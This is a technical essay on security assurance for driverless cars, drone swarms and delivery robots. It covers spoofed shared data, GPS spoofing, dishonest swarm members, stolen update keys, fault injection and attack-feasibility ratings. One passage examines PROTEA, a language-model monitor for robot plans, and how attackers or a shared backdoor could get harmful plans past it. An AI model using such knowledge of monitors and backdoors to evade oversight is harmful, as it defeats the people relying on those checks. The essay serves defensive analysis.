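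The new check relies mainly on the unusually strong signal that an attacker needs to outweigh the genuine data from other cars. An attacker can become much harder to detect by sending the false data at normal strength, but the attack is then less effective. In tests, this reduced detection in single frames to between 9% and 15%, but it also made the attack less precise and lowered its success rate from 75–94% to 42–68%.

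Other defences look for cars that agree with each other. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes one called ROBOSAC, which merges data from random groups of cars and compares each result with what the car sees for itself. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that it caught no more than 5% of their attacks, because a slightly shifted car still looks plausible. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) also questions whether a car can use its own data as the standard, because it assumes that an attacker may have corrupted any vehicle's data, including the car's own, as long as one vehicle remains honest.

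A car maker could also limit how its cars use shared data. If other cars' reports can add objects but can't move or remove any that the car's own sensors detect clearly, an attacker can't use those reports to hide a vehicle in plain view. The attacker could still cause needless braking by adding false objects, and the car would still depend on other cars for anything its own sensors can't detect.

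### A misled or dishonest member of a swarm

In a drone swarm, each drone steers by the positions that its neighbours report. A typical control program adds up three velocities:

velocity = towards the goal + away from obstacles + towards the formation

Suppose a drone is moving away from an obstacle at 2 metres per second, and the formation rule pulls it towards its neighbour by 0.3 metres per second for every metre of extra distance. An attacker sends the neighbour false satellite-navigation signals, which make the neighbour drift 10 metres farther away, on the far side of the obstacle. The pull grows to 3 metres per second, so the first drone flies towards the obstacle at 1 metre per second.

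Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, found in simulations that false GPS signals sent to one drone can make another drone in the swarm hit an obstacle. The drone that receives the false signals doesn't crash, so investigators may look for the fault in the wrong drone. Defences for single drones often ignore errors below 10 metres because satellite navigation is normally that imprecise. But the attacker has to know the swarm's route, its control program and the position of the obstacle.

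The team wrote two search programs to help developers find such weaknesses before a mission. SwarmFuzzGraph succeeded 48.8% of the time on one widely used control program and never on another. SwarmFuzzBinary found weaknesses in both, with success rates of 60.2% and 86.5%. These figures measure how often a search in a simulator finds a possible attack, and an attacker outdoors would probably succeed less often. A search that finds nothing can also be misleading, since a developer who used only SwarmFuzzGraph would have concluded that the second control program was safe.

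A dishonest robot can also join a swarm and report false data. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) studied swarms that admit new robots while they work. The robots estimated what fraction of a floor was white, and the correct answer was 0.25. An earlier defence rejected any estimate that differed from the swarm's average by more than 0.1, so the dishonest robots reported estimates 0.09 below the average.

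A simplified calculation shows what this can do. If a share *q* of the robots is dishonest and every honest robot reports 0.25, the average *m* settles where:

m = 0.25 − 0.09 × q / (1 − q)

If a third of the robots are dishonest, the swarm's estimate is 20.5%, and if half are, it is 16%. When more than about 53% of the robots are dishonest, the honest ones differ from the average by more than 0.1, so the defence starts to reject them and no longer keeps the estimate from falling towards zero.

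Zakir and colleagues instead let the robots vote on which robots to expel. Each robot uses its own method to choose suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that at least half of the voters name. New robots can't vote until they have contributed a certain number of valid estimates. In one experiment, dishonest robots kept joining a healthy swarm of 12. When newcomers needed ten estimates before voting, the dishonest share of the swarm rose as high as 80% but fell below a third by the end. When newcomers needed only one, the dishonest robots voted out the honest ones and came to make up 100% of the swarm.

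Recovery was easier than it might be in practice because no new dishonest robots joined in the last 15 minutes. Each setting was simulated ten times, and a single run of each with eight real robots followed a similar pattern. A patient attacker could also behave well for ten estimates and then vote. Probation therefore gives the swarm time to detect a dishonest newcomer, and the safety argument needs evidence that the swarm can do so before the newcomer votes.

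*Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes trials with real robots and up to four attackers, which could send false information, withhold votes or block other robots' cameras. Its design treats faults and attacks alike. That is reasonable if the swarm can tolerate a fixed number of bad robots, whatever the cause, but a fault or attack that affects more than a few robots will exceed that number. If all the robots run the same firmware, an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to compromise every honest robot.

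### One service that reaches every robot

Some attacks don't need to spread from robot to robot because a central service already connects the robots. An attacker with the certificate from one Shark robot vacuum could control others because the cloud service gave every certificate far too many permissions. These permissions also gave access to a vacuum's stored home map and Wi-Fi password, and on some models to its live camera. The fix was also made centrally, so owners did not have to install anything.

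Qu, Xu and Xiao report in their CCC talk *Skynet Starter Kit* that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. An attacker using this flaw doesn't need to be within Bluetooth range.

A stolen update key is worse still, because robots are designed to install any update with a valid signature. The company can't count on fixing them with another update. Makris points out that malicious code in a robot's start-up routine could prevent it from accepting new firmware, and someone would then have to collect and repair each machine by hand.

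An invented example compares the update key with separate break-ins. A company has 1,000 robots, and each has a 1% chance per year of being captured, independently of the others. On average, the attacker captures ten. Alternatively, the robots themselves are perfectly secure, but there is a 1% chance that someone steals the update key and captures all 1,000. The average is again ten. The table adds two ways of dividing the key, with the same 1% chance of theft for each part:

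| Arrangement | Average number captured per year | Chance of losing 100 or more | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate break-ins | 10 | Less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ |
| One update key | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| Ten keys, each for 100 robots | 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| Two keys, both needed for any update | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A safety case based only on the average would treat the first three arrangements as equal. But a company can send staff to switch off ten robots, and it probably can't do that for 1,000 robots that all drive into the road at the same moment. The 1% also understates the risk with the single key, because a thief who can gain 1,000 robots at once has good reason to try much harder.

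Requiring two keys helps the most, as long as the thefts are independent. If both keys are on the same server, or one employee can use both, the chance goes back to about 1%. Sending each update to a few robots first also limits the damage, but only if the malicious software misbehaves during the trial. An attacker can program it to wait until the whole fleet has installed it.

### Harm without a break-in

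An attacker can also exploit the way machines react to each other. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten drones outdoors and sent another drone towards them. The swarm turned together, spread out for a moment and lined up again within seconds. It did well as a test of resilience, but the same reaction lets an outsider decide when the swarm turns, which could be dangerous beside a building or another aircraft. The swarm responds most strongly when it is tuned between loose and tightly aligned flight, so the tuning that helps it avoid a threat also gives an attacker more influence.

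Someone could step in front of a delivery robot to make it swerve towards the kerb, causing a driverless car to brake in front of a cyclist. Both machines would have behaved as their designers intended, and neither one's logs would show a break-in.

Two cautious machines can also block each other. Suppose a delivery robot and another company's cleaning robot both wait whenever a machine is within two metres. If somebody narrows the pavement with a rubbish bin and the robots meet there, neither will move. Dstl warns that inaction can be as dangerous as interference, and two stationary robots could block a fire exit or force a wheelchair user into the road.

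If two robots block each other by accident, each can decide at random every few seconds whether to move or wait. There is a 50% chance each time that exactly one of them moves, so the chance that they are still stuck after five attempts is about 3%. This doesn't work against a person who stays to obstruct whichever robot moves first. A fixed rule, such as priority for the robot going uphill, would be quicker, but both companies would have to adopt the same one.

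### Who is responsible for the combination?

A delivery company and a cleaning company can each have a sound assurance argument for its own robot, even though the two arguments contradict each other. Each may assume that other machines will move aside within ten seconds, which looks reasonable until someone reads both arguments. Dstl admits that there is no good answer yet about which system should then change.

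Testing can't replace this comparison, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. If each machine can be in 100 relevant situations, two machines have 10,000 possible combinations and three have a million.

The problem is easier where one organisation runs the whole site. In *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process*, Šurković, Hanić and colleagues wrote a joint safety and security argument for a quarry where unmanned electric carriers work with other machines such as wheel loaders. They started from hazards safety engineers had already listed, such as a collision, and looked for attacks that could cause each one. For example, an attacker could flood a carrier's internal network with useless messages to block an emergency stop command. The argument then needs a claim that this can't happen, and the countermeasures, such as checking who sent each message, become safety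 requirements.

This method gives attacks a definite place in a safety argument, but the bottom of the example contains only the names of four countermeasures, with no test results to show that they work. The attack is also inside a single vehicle, so the example is little help in understanding a dishonest carrier that misleads the others. And unlike the quarry, a public pavement has nobody who can both obtain every machine's design and refuse entry to a machine that doesn't fit.

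Whoever chooses to combine systems should reasonably be responsible for the assurance argument about the combination. In a quarry, that is the operator. For a delivery company's own robots, cloud service and control station, it is the company. For a pavement, the best candidate is the city that issues the permits. It could require each company to state what it assumes about other machines and what it guarantees about its own robots, then check that every assumption has a matching guarantee. Where nobody does this, each company should assume that other machines may behave badly and show that its own robots remain safe anyway.

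Somebody also has to keep the joint argument up to date. Šurković and colleagues expect arguments that cover attackers to need revising more often than those that cover only accidents, because attackers adapt and systems change. If five companies on the same pavement each update their software once a month, the combined system changes 60 times a year, and any of those changes could break an assumption in another company's argument. The permit therefore also has to specify which changes a company must announce to the others before making them.

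## Do backup channels and monitors work against an attacker?

A company that can't rule out a backdoor, a flipped bit or a connected system that sends false data can still limit what its robots do when something goes wrong. Engineers usually do this by building several channels that do the same job and check each other, such as a camera and a lidar that both look for obstacles, or by adding a monitor. A monitor is a simple program or circuit without AI that watches the complicated part and can put the machine in a safe state, usually by stopping it. Both methods protect well against accidents, but they protect against an attacker only if the same attack can't also defeat the other channels or the monitor.

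### How often two channels fail together

Suppose that each of two channels misses an obstacle once in 1,000 uses, so *p* is 0.001. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is *p* × *p*, or one in a million. But some failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as fog. If β is the share of each channel's failures with a common cause, then:

P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

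With a β of 0.1, this gives 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one in 10,000. The pair fails 100 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a common cause, the rate of joint failures would double to two in a million.

If one trigger defeats both channels, they fail together whenever the attacker shows it, and adding more channels with the same weakness would not help.

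Even without an attacker, engineers rarely build backup channels that fail independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reviews experiments in which different people wrote programs for the same task. Adding a second program typically made failures 10 to 100 times rarer. If each channel fails once in 1,000 uses, both would fail together once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so programmers working separately make similar mistakes.

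### What creates a shared weakness

Two channels can look different on a diagram and still have a lot in common:

- Training data. Two models that learned from the same poisoned images can respond to the same trigger, even if their designs differ. They can also learn the same accidental shortcut.
- Pretrained models. Two suppliers may adapt the same public model, and a backdoor in the original may survive in both versions.
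- Chips. If both models run on one graphics processor, a corrupted mathematics library can ruin both.
- Software. Two computers that accept the same update key will both install a malicious update signed with it.
- Sensors. Two excellent models that share a camera will both receive a distorted image if somebody puts tape over the lens.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend varying the development tools, model designs, training data and sensor manufacturers, and separating the testers from the developers. They also warn that more variety can make a system more complex and give attackers more targets.

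Retraining can undo some of this work. In one of their experiments, a model sorted network traffic into normal sessions and attacks. Retraining on more data raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but it now misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously classified correctly. These made up nearly half of its remaining errors. Similarly, an update could improve a camera model's average score but stop it from recognising objects that the lidar misses. A developer therefore has to test the channels together after every update.

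### Combined sensors under attack

The rule for combining channels decides which attacks become harder. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of hiding a real pedestrian from any one sensor, and a 30% chance of making any one sensor report a pedestrian who isn't there. If the attempts on different sensors are independent, the chances are:

| Rule for braking | Attacker hides a real pedestrian | Attacker causes a needless stop |
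|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 30% | 30% |
| Brake if either of two sensors reports a pedestrian | 9% | 51% |
| Brake only if both sensors report one | 51% | 9% |
| Brake if at least two of three sensors report one | 22% | 22% |

With two sensors, each rule protects against one attack but weakens protection against the other. A third sensor helps against both, but only if the attacker has to fool each sensor separately.

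Researchers have built single objects that fool several sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes 3D-printed objects shaped to mislead both camera and lidar, so that a car fails to detect them and could drive into them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several types of object and several programs for combining sensor data. The researchers also confirmed the attack with printed objects and real sensors. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes an object that combines a smooth metal surface, a coloured patch and reflective material to deceive radar, camera and lidar together.

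An attacker may also need to fool only one sensor if the false reading agrees with what the others report. Some cars match a lidar detection to a camera detection by drawing a box around each in the camera image and measuring the overlap:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Suppose the system matches a camera detection to a lidar detection when their boxes overlap by more than 0.5. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car that is 1.8 metres wide and 20 metres away appears 90 pixels wide. A lidar ghost of the same size at 15 metres would be 120 pixels wide when projected onto the image. If the boxes have the same centre and shape, the overlap is (90/120)², or 0.56. The system could therefore accept the ghost as the real car and place it 5 metres too close, even though nobody has tampered with the camera. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan,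 2026) mentions "frustum attacks", which use this kind of agreement between camera and lidar.

There is less evidence that combined sensors stop attacks, and most of it is indirect. *Navigating Threats* reports a study in which attacking camera and lidar together worked better than attacking either alone, which suggests that the second sensor gives some protection against an attack on the first. A stronger example is the comparison of shared data between cars, which caught most attacks that invented or hid a vehicle but very few that slightly shifted a real one. Cross-checks that otherwise work well can work poorly against attackers who plan for them.

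Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driverless cars' perception. Only six of the attacks targeted the step that combines the sensors' data. Sixteen studies proposed using several sensors as a defence, often without testing whether this would stop the attack they had demonstrated. An evaluator should not accept an untested proposal as evidence that the defence works.

### Does an attack on one model work on another?

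Developers sometimes train two models separately, hoping that an input that fools one will not fool the other. The evidence that this works is mixed. The 3D-printed objects also fooled sensor-combining programs other than the one used to design them. The FlyTrap umbrella fooled unfamiliar commercial drones, but the traffic-sign stickers that fooled research models almost always failed on commercial cars. These results come from complete products with different sensors and software, so they don't isolate the effect of separate training.

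The developer can measure that effect on its own two models:

transfer rate = attacks that fool both A and B / attacks that fool A

Suppose testers create 1,000 altered images that fool model A, and 60 of them also fool model B, a transfer rate of 6%. An attacker who can buy a robot can try all 1,000 images at home and use only the 60 that fool both models. The low transfer rate protects against an attacker who can't test model B, but it only slows down one who can. It doesn't support a claim that the pair will resist 94% of attacks. Testers should also design images to fool both models at once, as a determined attacker would.

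### Fault injection against duplicated processors

Cars use a stricter kind of duplication called lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same instructions and a comparator raises an alarm if their results differ. The comparator would miss identical errors, so designers run one core slightly behind the other, as *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) explains. A disturbance that hits both cores at the same moment should then cause different errors, because the cores are in different states.

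ASIL D is the highest level in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. Chips certified to this level rely mostly on lockstep, and many people thought that it would also prevent fault injection, according to the conference abstract *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security*. In 2017 Wiersma and Pareja tested two of these chips and found that the safety mechanisms did not protect them adequately. Each of the two experimental setups took about a week to prepare, but once an attacker has found the right conditions, repeating the attack takes less than an hour. According to *An Approach for Building Security Resilience in AUTOSAR Based Safety Critical Systems*, disturbing the chips' power supply made them skip instructions, and lockstep did not detect it.

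An attacker could also target the comparator. *SYNFI* (2022) presents a tool that searches chip designs for such weaknesses before manufacture, and applies it to OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with lockstep cores. The paper found that if an attacker had already changed an instruction address in one core, one further fault in the error-detection circuit could suppress the alarm.

Needing two faults makes an attack harder. If each succeeded independently at the 1.4% rate reported for one set of voltage attacks, both would succeed about once in 5,100 attempts. An attacker trying once a second would have about a 50% chance of success within an hour. Needing that much time is a serious obstacle for a thief beside a parked robot, but not for an owner who has the robot at home.

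None of this invalidates the ASIL D certificate, which supports a claim about random faults. Breier and Hou (2026) conclude in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that safety mechanisms alone do not provide resistance to deliberate faults. One successful fault can be enough for an attacker if it affects a decision that other protections depend on, such as whether to accept an update. An assurance argument that covers fault injection therefore requires tests in which specialists attack the actual chip.

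### What a simple monitor can do

A monitor can do a simpler job than the main system. The delivery robot's model has to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, but a monitor can brake for any solid object in the robot's path. A backdoor in the pedestrian model can't change that rule, and engineers can write the rule down, test it thoroughly and perhaps prove that the monitor's program follows it.

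Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a monitor into three guards in their safety argument templates for Dstl. For the delivery robot, an environmental guard could check that the robot is on a permitted pavement in daylight. A health guard could check that the camera and main computer are working, and a behaviour guard could check speed and distance. The argument also has to show that the three guards together are enough and that the recovery action is safe.

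A simple rule still depends on a working sensor. Bloomfield and colleagues' 2020 project included a golf cart with a lidar system that covered its cameras' blind spot and could override the main system. In laboratory tests, the lidar sometimes missed an obstacle in that blind spot or measured its distance poorly. According to the lidar data, the cart should also have stopped much earlier than it did. The blind-spot problem had not appeared in the team's simulator, so evidence for a monitor has to include tests on the real machine.

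### PROTEA: a language model as the checker

Simple limits can't catch every harmful action. A household robot might pour bleach into a cup, carry the cup to a table and later use it to serve coffee, all at a safe speed. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), the plan checker from Binghamton, uses a second language model to look for such plans. It removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. For each action, one call to the model judges whether the action is harmful. If it is, the robot halts. Otherwise, another call updates the description.

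To test this, the team started with 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviour from a collection of 91 examples, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler check that shows the judge the whole plan at once. Recall is the share of harmful plans the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

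| Judge | Whole plan: recall | Whole plan: precision | PROTEA: recall | PROTEA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

For these three models, the step-by-step method caught no more harm and raised many more false alarms. The judges flagged innocent actions such as walking towards a bin. Three other models did much worse in the whole-plan check, with recall between 50.7% and 78.7%, which PROTEA improved substantially. The best method therefore depends on the judge, and a developer has to compare the methods again after replacing the judge model.

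For every 100 harmful plans in the test, Grok-3-mini wrongly flagged about 7 harmless ones in the whole-plan check and about 43 with PROTEA. If the test contained equal numbers of harmless and harmful plans, a robot that made 20 harmless plans a day would stop unnecessarily once or twice a day with the whole-plan check and eight or nine times with PROTEA.

Even with the best recall, 95.5%, an attacker who could try 15 different harmful plans would have about an even chance of getting at least one past the judge, if its mistakes were independent. The harmful plans in the test were also not designed to fool the judge. Newer models may catch more, but PROTEA assumes that the judge is trustworthy and knows the true state of the room. If an attacker has made the robot's perception report bleach as water, the judge will receive the same false report. If the planner and the judge come from the same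 pretrained model, one backdoor could affect both.

PROTEA's results can support a claim that it catches a measured share of certain harmful plans, but not that it keeps every harmful plan from reaching the motors. To prevent the worst outcomes, the developer still needs fixed limits that don't depend on a language model, such as giving the robot no means of switching on the stove.

### When the safe state is the target

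An attacker who wants to cause disruption can target the monitor, because triggering it stops the machine. The golf cart was especially easy to stop because its vision system sometimes misjudged objects at a safe distance as too close, and a single brake signal forced the cart to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The team proposed making the cart brake only after several brake signals in a row.

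Requiring three readings in a row before braking would reduce accidental stops. Suppose a delivery robot takes ten readings a second and 1% of them falsely call for braking, independently of each other. It would stop by mistake about every ten seconds if one reading were enough, but only about once in 28 hours if it needed three in a row. But an attacker who can hold a misleading picture in front of the camera needs to keep it there for only a third of a second to cause a stop. The rule also delays every real emergency stop by 0.2 seconds, so a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 30 centimetres before it starts to brake.

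A flaw that triggers every monitor in a fleet is more serious. If 1,000 robots halt at once and each needs five minutes of a remote operator's time, ten operators will take more than eight hours to restart them all. Meanwhile, some robots may be blocking fire exits or level crossings. An assurance argument should therefore treat a forced stop as a dangerous event in its own right.

The company can give the robot several responses. A doubtful reading could make it slow down, and one that persists could send it to the edge of the pavement. Only an obstacle within stopping distance would cause an immediate halt. An attacker could still stop the robot by standing in front of it, but would find it harder to choose where it stays. But moving to the edge requires working perception and steering, so if either is no longer reliable, the robot may have to stop where it is.

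### What a monitor must not share

For each thing a monitor shares with the system it watches, an evaluator should ask whether one attack could disable both:

| Shared item | How one attack defeats both | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A covered or deceived camera misleads both | A different kind of sensor in another place |
| Processor, memory or power supply | One fault or malicious program affects both | A separate small computer with its own supply |
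| Training data or pretrained model | One trigger works on both | Fixed rules and no trained model |
| Update key or administrator | One stolen key or dishonest employee changes both | Separate keys held by different people |
| Path to the brakes | The main computer blocks or overrules the stop command | A direct connection that the main computer can't overrule |

An owner can still disconnect a separate monitor, and Breier and Hou give a disabled safety monitor as an example of how owners can endanger others. One countermeasure is to release the brakes only while the monitor sends a regular signal, so that a robot without a working monitor can't move. However, anyone who can interrupt the signal can then stop the robot.

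With this separation, the monitor can support claims that it limits the robot's speed, brakes for solid objects that its own sensor detects, and stops the robot when it no longer receives signals from the main computer. It can't support claims that the robot recognises pedestrians, delivers to the right address or resists attempts to stop it.

The calculation behind those claims should assume that the main system fails. Suppose the pedestrian model fails once in 1,000 uses and the monitor once in 10,000. If the failures are accidental and independent, both fail together once in ten million uses. If an attacker can make the model fail at will, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts at best. The attacker can make this more likely by choosing the conditions in which the monitor's sensor works worst. Testers therefore have to look for those conditions, such as glass doors, dark clothing or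 very low obstacles, and the company should base its claim on the monitor's performance in them.

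## How should the likelihood of an attack be rated?

Engineers can estimate a monitor's rate of accidental failure by counting its failures over many hours of use and assuming that the future will resemble the past. This method doesn't work for the rate of attacks, because an attacker looks for the weakest path into a system and changes plans when the defences change.

Suppose ten unrelated faults each stop a delivery robot once in 1,000 hours on average. If the company repairs nine of them, the robot stops 90% less often. But if ten security flaws each let an outsider stop the robot and the company repairs nine, the outsider can use the tenth, and the number of attacks may not fall at all. Accident rates add up, while the difficulty of an attack depends on the easiest path:

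accident rate = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

ease of attack = max(φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ)

Here each λ is the rate of one fault, and each φ is a rating of how easy one attack path is. Attackers also adapt to defenses. About a year after Nvidia recommended error correction against Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, researchers had found a way around the error correction. Cosmic rays also flip bits, but they do so in much the same way whatever the memory's design.

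Security engineers therefore usually rate an attack's feasibility, meaning how little time, skill, access and equipment it would take. Feasibility leaves out whether anybody wants to carry out the attack, so it is not a probability. For example, almost anyone could cut a parked car's brake line, but few people do. Leaving out motive makes sense for a machine that may be in service for over a decade, since nobody can predict who will have a grudge against its maker by then. However, a developer may spend money defending against attacks that nobody would attempt.

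### The steps of a TARA

The car industry rates attacks through a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). It follows ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles that appeared in August 2021. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), the standard gives high-level steps but no use cases. A delivery company could apply the same steps to the check that decides whether a robot accepts a software update:

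1. Identify the assets. The asset here is the update check, and the property to protect is its integrity. The team also describes the damage that could follow, such as a robot driving into a pedestrian.
2. Identify the threat scenarios. Someone makes the robot accept software that the company did not sign.
3. Rate the impact. The team rates the damage as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. An injured pedestrian could make the safety impact severe.
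4. Analyse the attack paths. An attacker could open the robot and use a debug port, a connection that lets engineers read and control a chip during development. Alternatively, the attacker could disturb the chip while it checks the signature.
5. Rate the feasibility of each path as very low, low, medium or high. The standard's example gives the threat scenario the rating of its most feasible path.
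6. Determine the risk, a number from 1 to 5, from the impact and the feasibility. In the standard's example matrix, a severe impact gives a risk of 5 if feasibility is high and 2 if it is very low.
7. Decide what to do. The company can avoid the risk, reduce it, share it or accept it. If it shares the risk, or accepts it because of certain assumptions, it records its reasons as a claim.

*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) explains that the results can then support an assurance argument, which the standard also calls for. But rating a serious attack's feasibility too low in the fifth step can exclude it from all the later work.

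### What the law requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which includes amendments in force since January 2025, requires a risk assessment before a new type of car, lorry, motorcycle or trailer with an electronic control unit can be approved. The assessment must cover the vehicle's critical parts, their interactions and any external systems, and must consider every threat listed in the regulation. An approval authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer leaves out any of these threats. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its defences still work. VicOne's *UN R155 compliance* gives the starting dates as July 2024 for all new vehicles in the European Union and June 2026 for new vehicle types in Great Britain.

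The regulation's list includes hijacked servers, stolen update keys, false satellite-navigation signals, forgotten debug ports and unauthorised sensors, but not poisoned training data or images designed to fool a model. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so these attacks are not exempt. But an authority that checks only the listed threats could approve a car whose maker never considered them.

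The EU's AI Act has the opposite gap, since its article on robustness and cybersecurity does not mention attacks on hardware. The article, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, says that defences for high-risk AI systems must include, where appropriate, measures against poisoned data, poisoned pretrained models and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It also requires resilience to faults and to errors that arise from interaction with other systems, and suggests backup systems as one way to achieve it. Backup systems may do little against a deliberate fault, as the evidence on backup channels shows.

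This rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed it from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI in listed high-risk uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the rule partly because the supporting standards were late. The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), was still a draft in July.

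The same regulation moved machinery to a list of products to which Article 15 does not apply directly. Cars and aircraft were already on that list. The European Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, and must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes certain aviation rules. The Act's effect on driverless cars, drones and many robots will therefore depend largely on rules for each industry, some of which do not exist yet.

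*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, already makes some of this analysis compulsory in British defence. Project teams must analyse the risk of data poisoning as early as practicable, and consider misleading inputs that could cause a wrong output. They must also record where data came from, and show that a system still performs well after a substantial change such as a new processor. The rules do not mention deliberate faults in that processor. Their cover note describes them as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

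| Rules | Training data | Computing hardware | Inputs | Connected systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Not named | Debug ports and unauthorised parts, but not fault injection | False signals and tampered sensors, but not inputs designed to fool a model | Named in detail |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Named | Not named | Named | Only as a source of errors |
| JSP 936 | Named | Changes of hardware, but not attacks on it | Named | In general terms |

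A developer who uses one of these texts as a checklist will miss at least one kind of attack. None of the three prescribes how to calculate feasibility, so two companies can both comply and still rate the same attack very differently.

### Two methods that ignore the design

ISO/SAE 21434 offers three example methods for rating the feasibility of an attack. In October 2026 Breier and Hou showed that two of them give a very low feasibility rating to every attack that requires physical access, however badly the developer has protected the hardware.

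The simplest method rates likelihood only by how the attacker reaches the target. An attack over a network is rated high, one from an adjacent network is rated medium, one that needs local access is rated low, and one that needs physical access is rated very low.

The vulnerability-score method looks more precise. It uses part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used way to score software flaws, and multiplies four numbers:

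E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

- *V* depends on how the attacker reaches the target. For physical access it is 0.20.
- *C* depends on how complex the attack is, and is at most 0.77.
- *P* depends on what access rights the attacker already needs, and is at most 0.85.
- *U* depends on whether a user has to do something first, and is at most 0.85.

Higher values mean an easier attack. The easiest possible physical attack therefore scores:

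E = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91

The standard's example rates any score up to 1.05 as very low, and no physical attack can score higher than that. A more typical hardware attack, with high complexity, scores 0.52, while a network attack can score up to 3.89.

Suppose one company leaves a debug port open, and anyone who connects to it can read a key that unlocks the whole fleet. Another keeps its key in a security chip that specialists have tested. Both methods give the two keys the same feasibility rating and a risk of at most 2 out of 5. Breier and Hou report that in their experience many organisations act only on risks of 3 or more, so the first company might never close the port. The standard's example for deciding how rigorous the security work should be has the same flaw, because it also assigns physical attacks the lowest level for each degree of impact.

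### One attack with four ratings

The remaining method can distinguish between an open port and a tested chip. It gives points for five things that an attacker needs, and a higher total means a less feasible attack:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
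| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Breier and Hou applied this method to an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip accept software it should reject. The chip in the example has no specific protection against such faults. The first person to attempt the attack needs up to six months to find the right position and timing (17 points), expert skill (6) and specialised equipment (4). Even with unlimited access, the total is 27. After somebody has published the method, a follower may need only a week, which scores 1 point instead of 17:

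| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Owner, after publication | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Workshop employee, after publication | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Stranger, after publication | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

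The chip is the same in all four rows. Publication lowers the total by 16 points, and an owner scores 10 points fewer than a stranger because the owner can keep the car in a garage for as long as the attack takes. If the impact is major, the risk ranges from 1 to 4 depending on which row the analyst assumes.

The scale exaggerates some small differences. If the first attacker needed four weeks, the elapsed time would score 4 and the total would be 14, which is medium. At five weeks, the elapsed time would score 17 and the total would be 27, which is very low. Few analysts could predict so precisely how long an untried attack would take. Breier and Hou also cite criticism from within the car industry that the method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts understand the window of opportunity very differently.

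An analyst can't tell from a design diagram how much time or equipment an attack needs. A very low likelihood rating for a hardware attack therefore amounts to a claim that the chip resists it, even if nobody has tested the chip.

### Attacker profiles and easier paths

Breier and Hou keep the standard's impact scales and risk matrix but add rules for choosing the ratings. The team first declares which attackers it is considering. The proposal includes the owner, the workshop, the stranger, an analyst who buys a used part of the same type and studies it in a laboratory, and a remote attacker who already runs software on the vehicle. Teams easily overlook the owner because the standard rates harm to road users, and they forget that owners can endanger others as well as themselves.

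The team also lists every secret key and notes whether several vehicles share it. It then lists every decision that protects the system, such as whether to accept an update, and records the actual state of every debug port in the finished product. These checks cost little compared with a specialist laboratory test.

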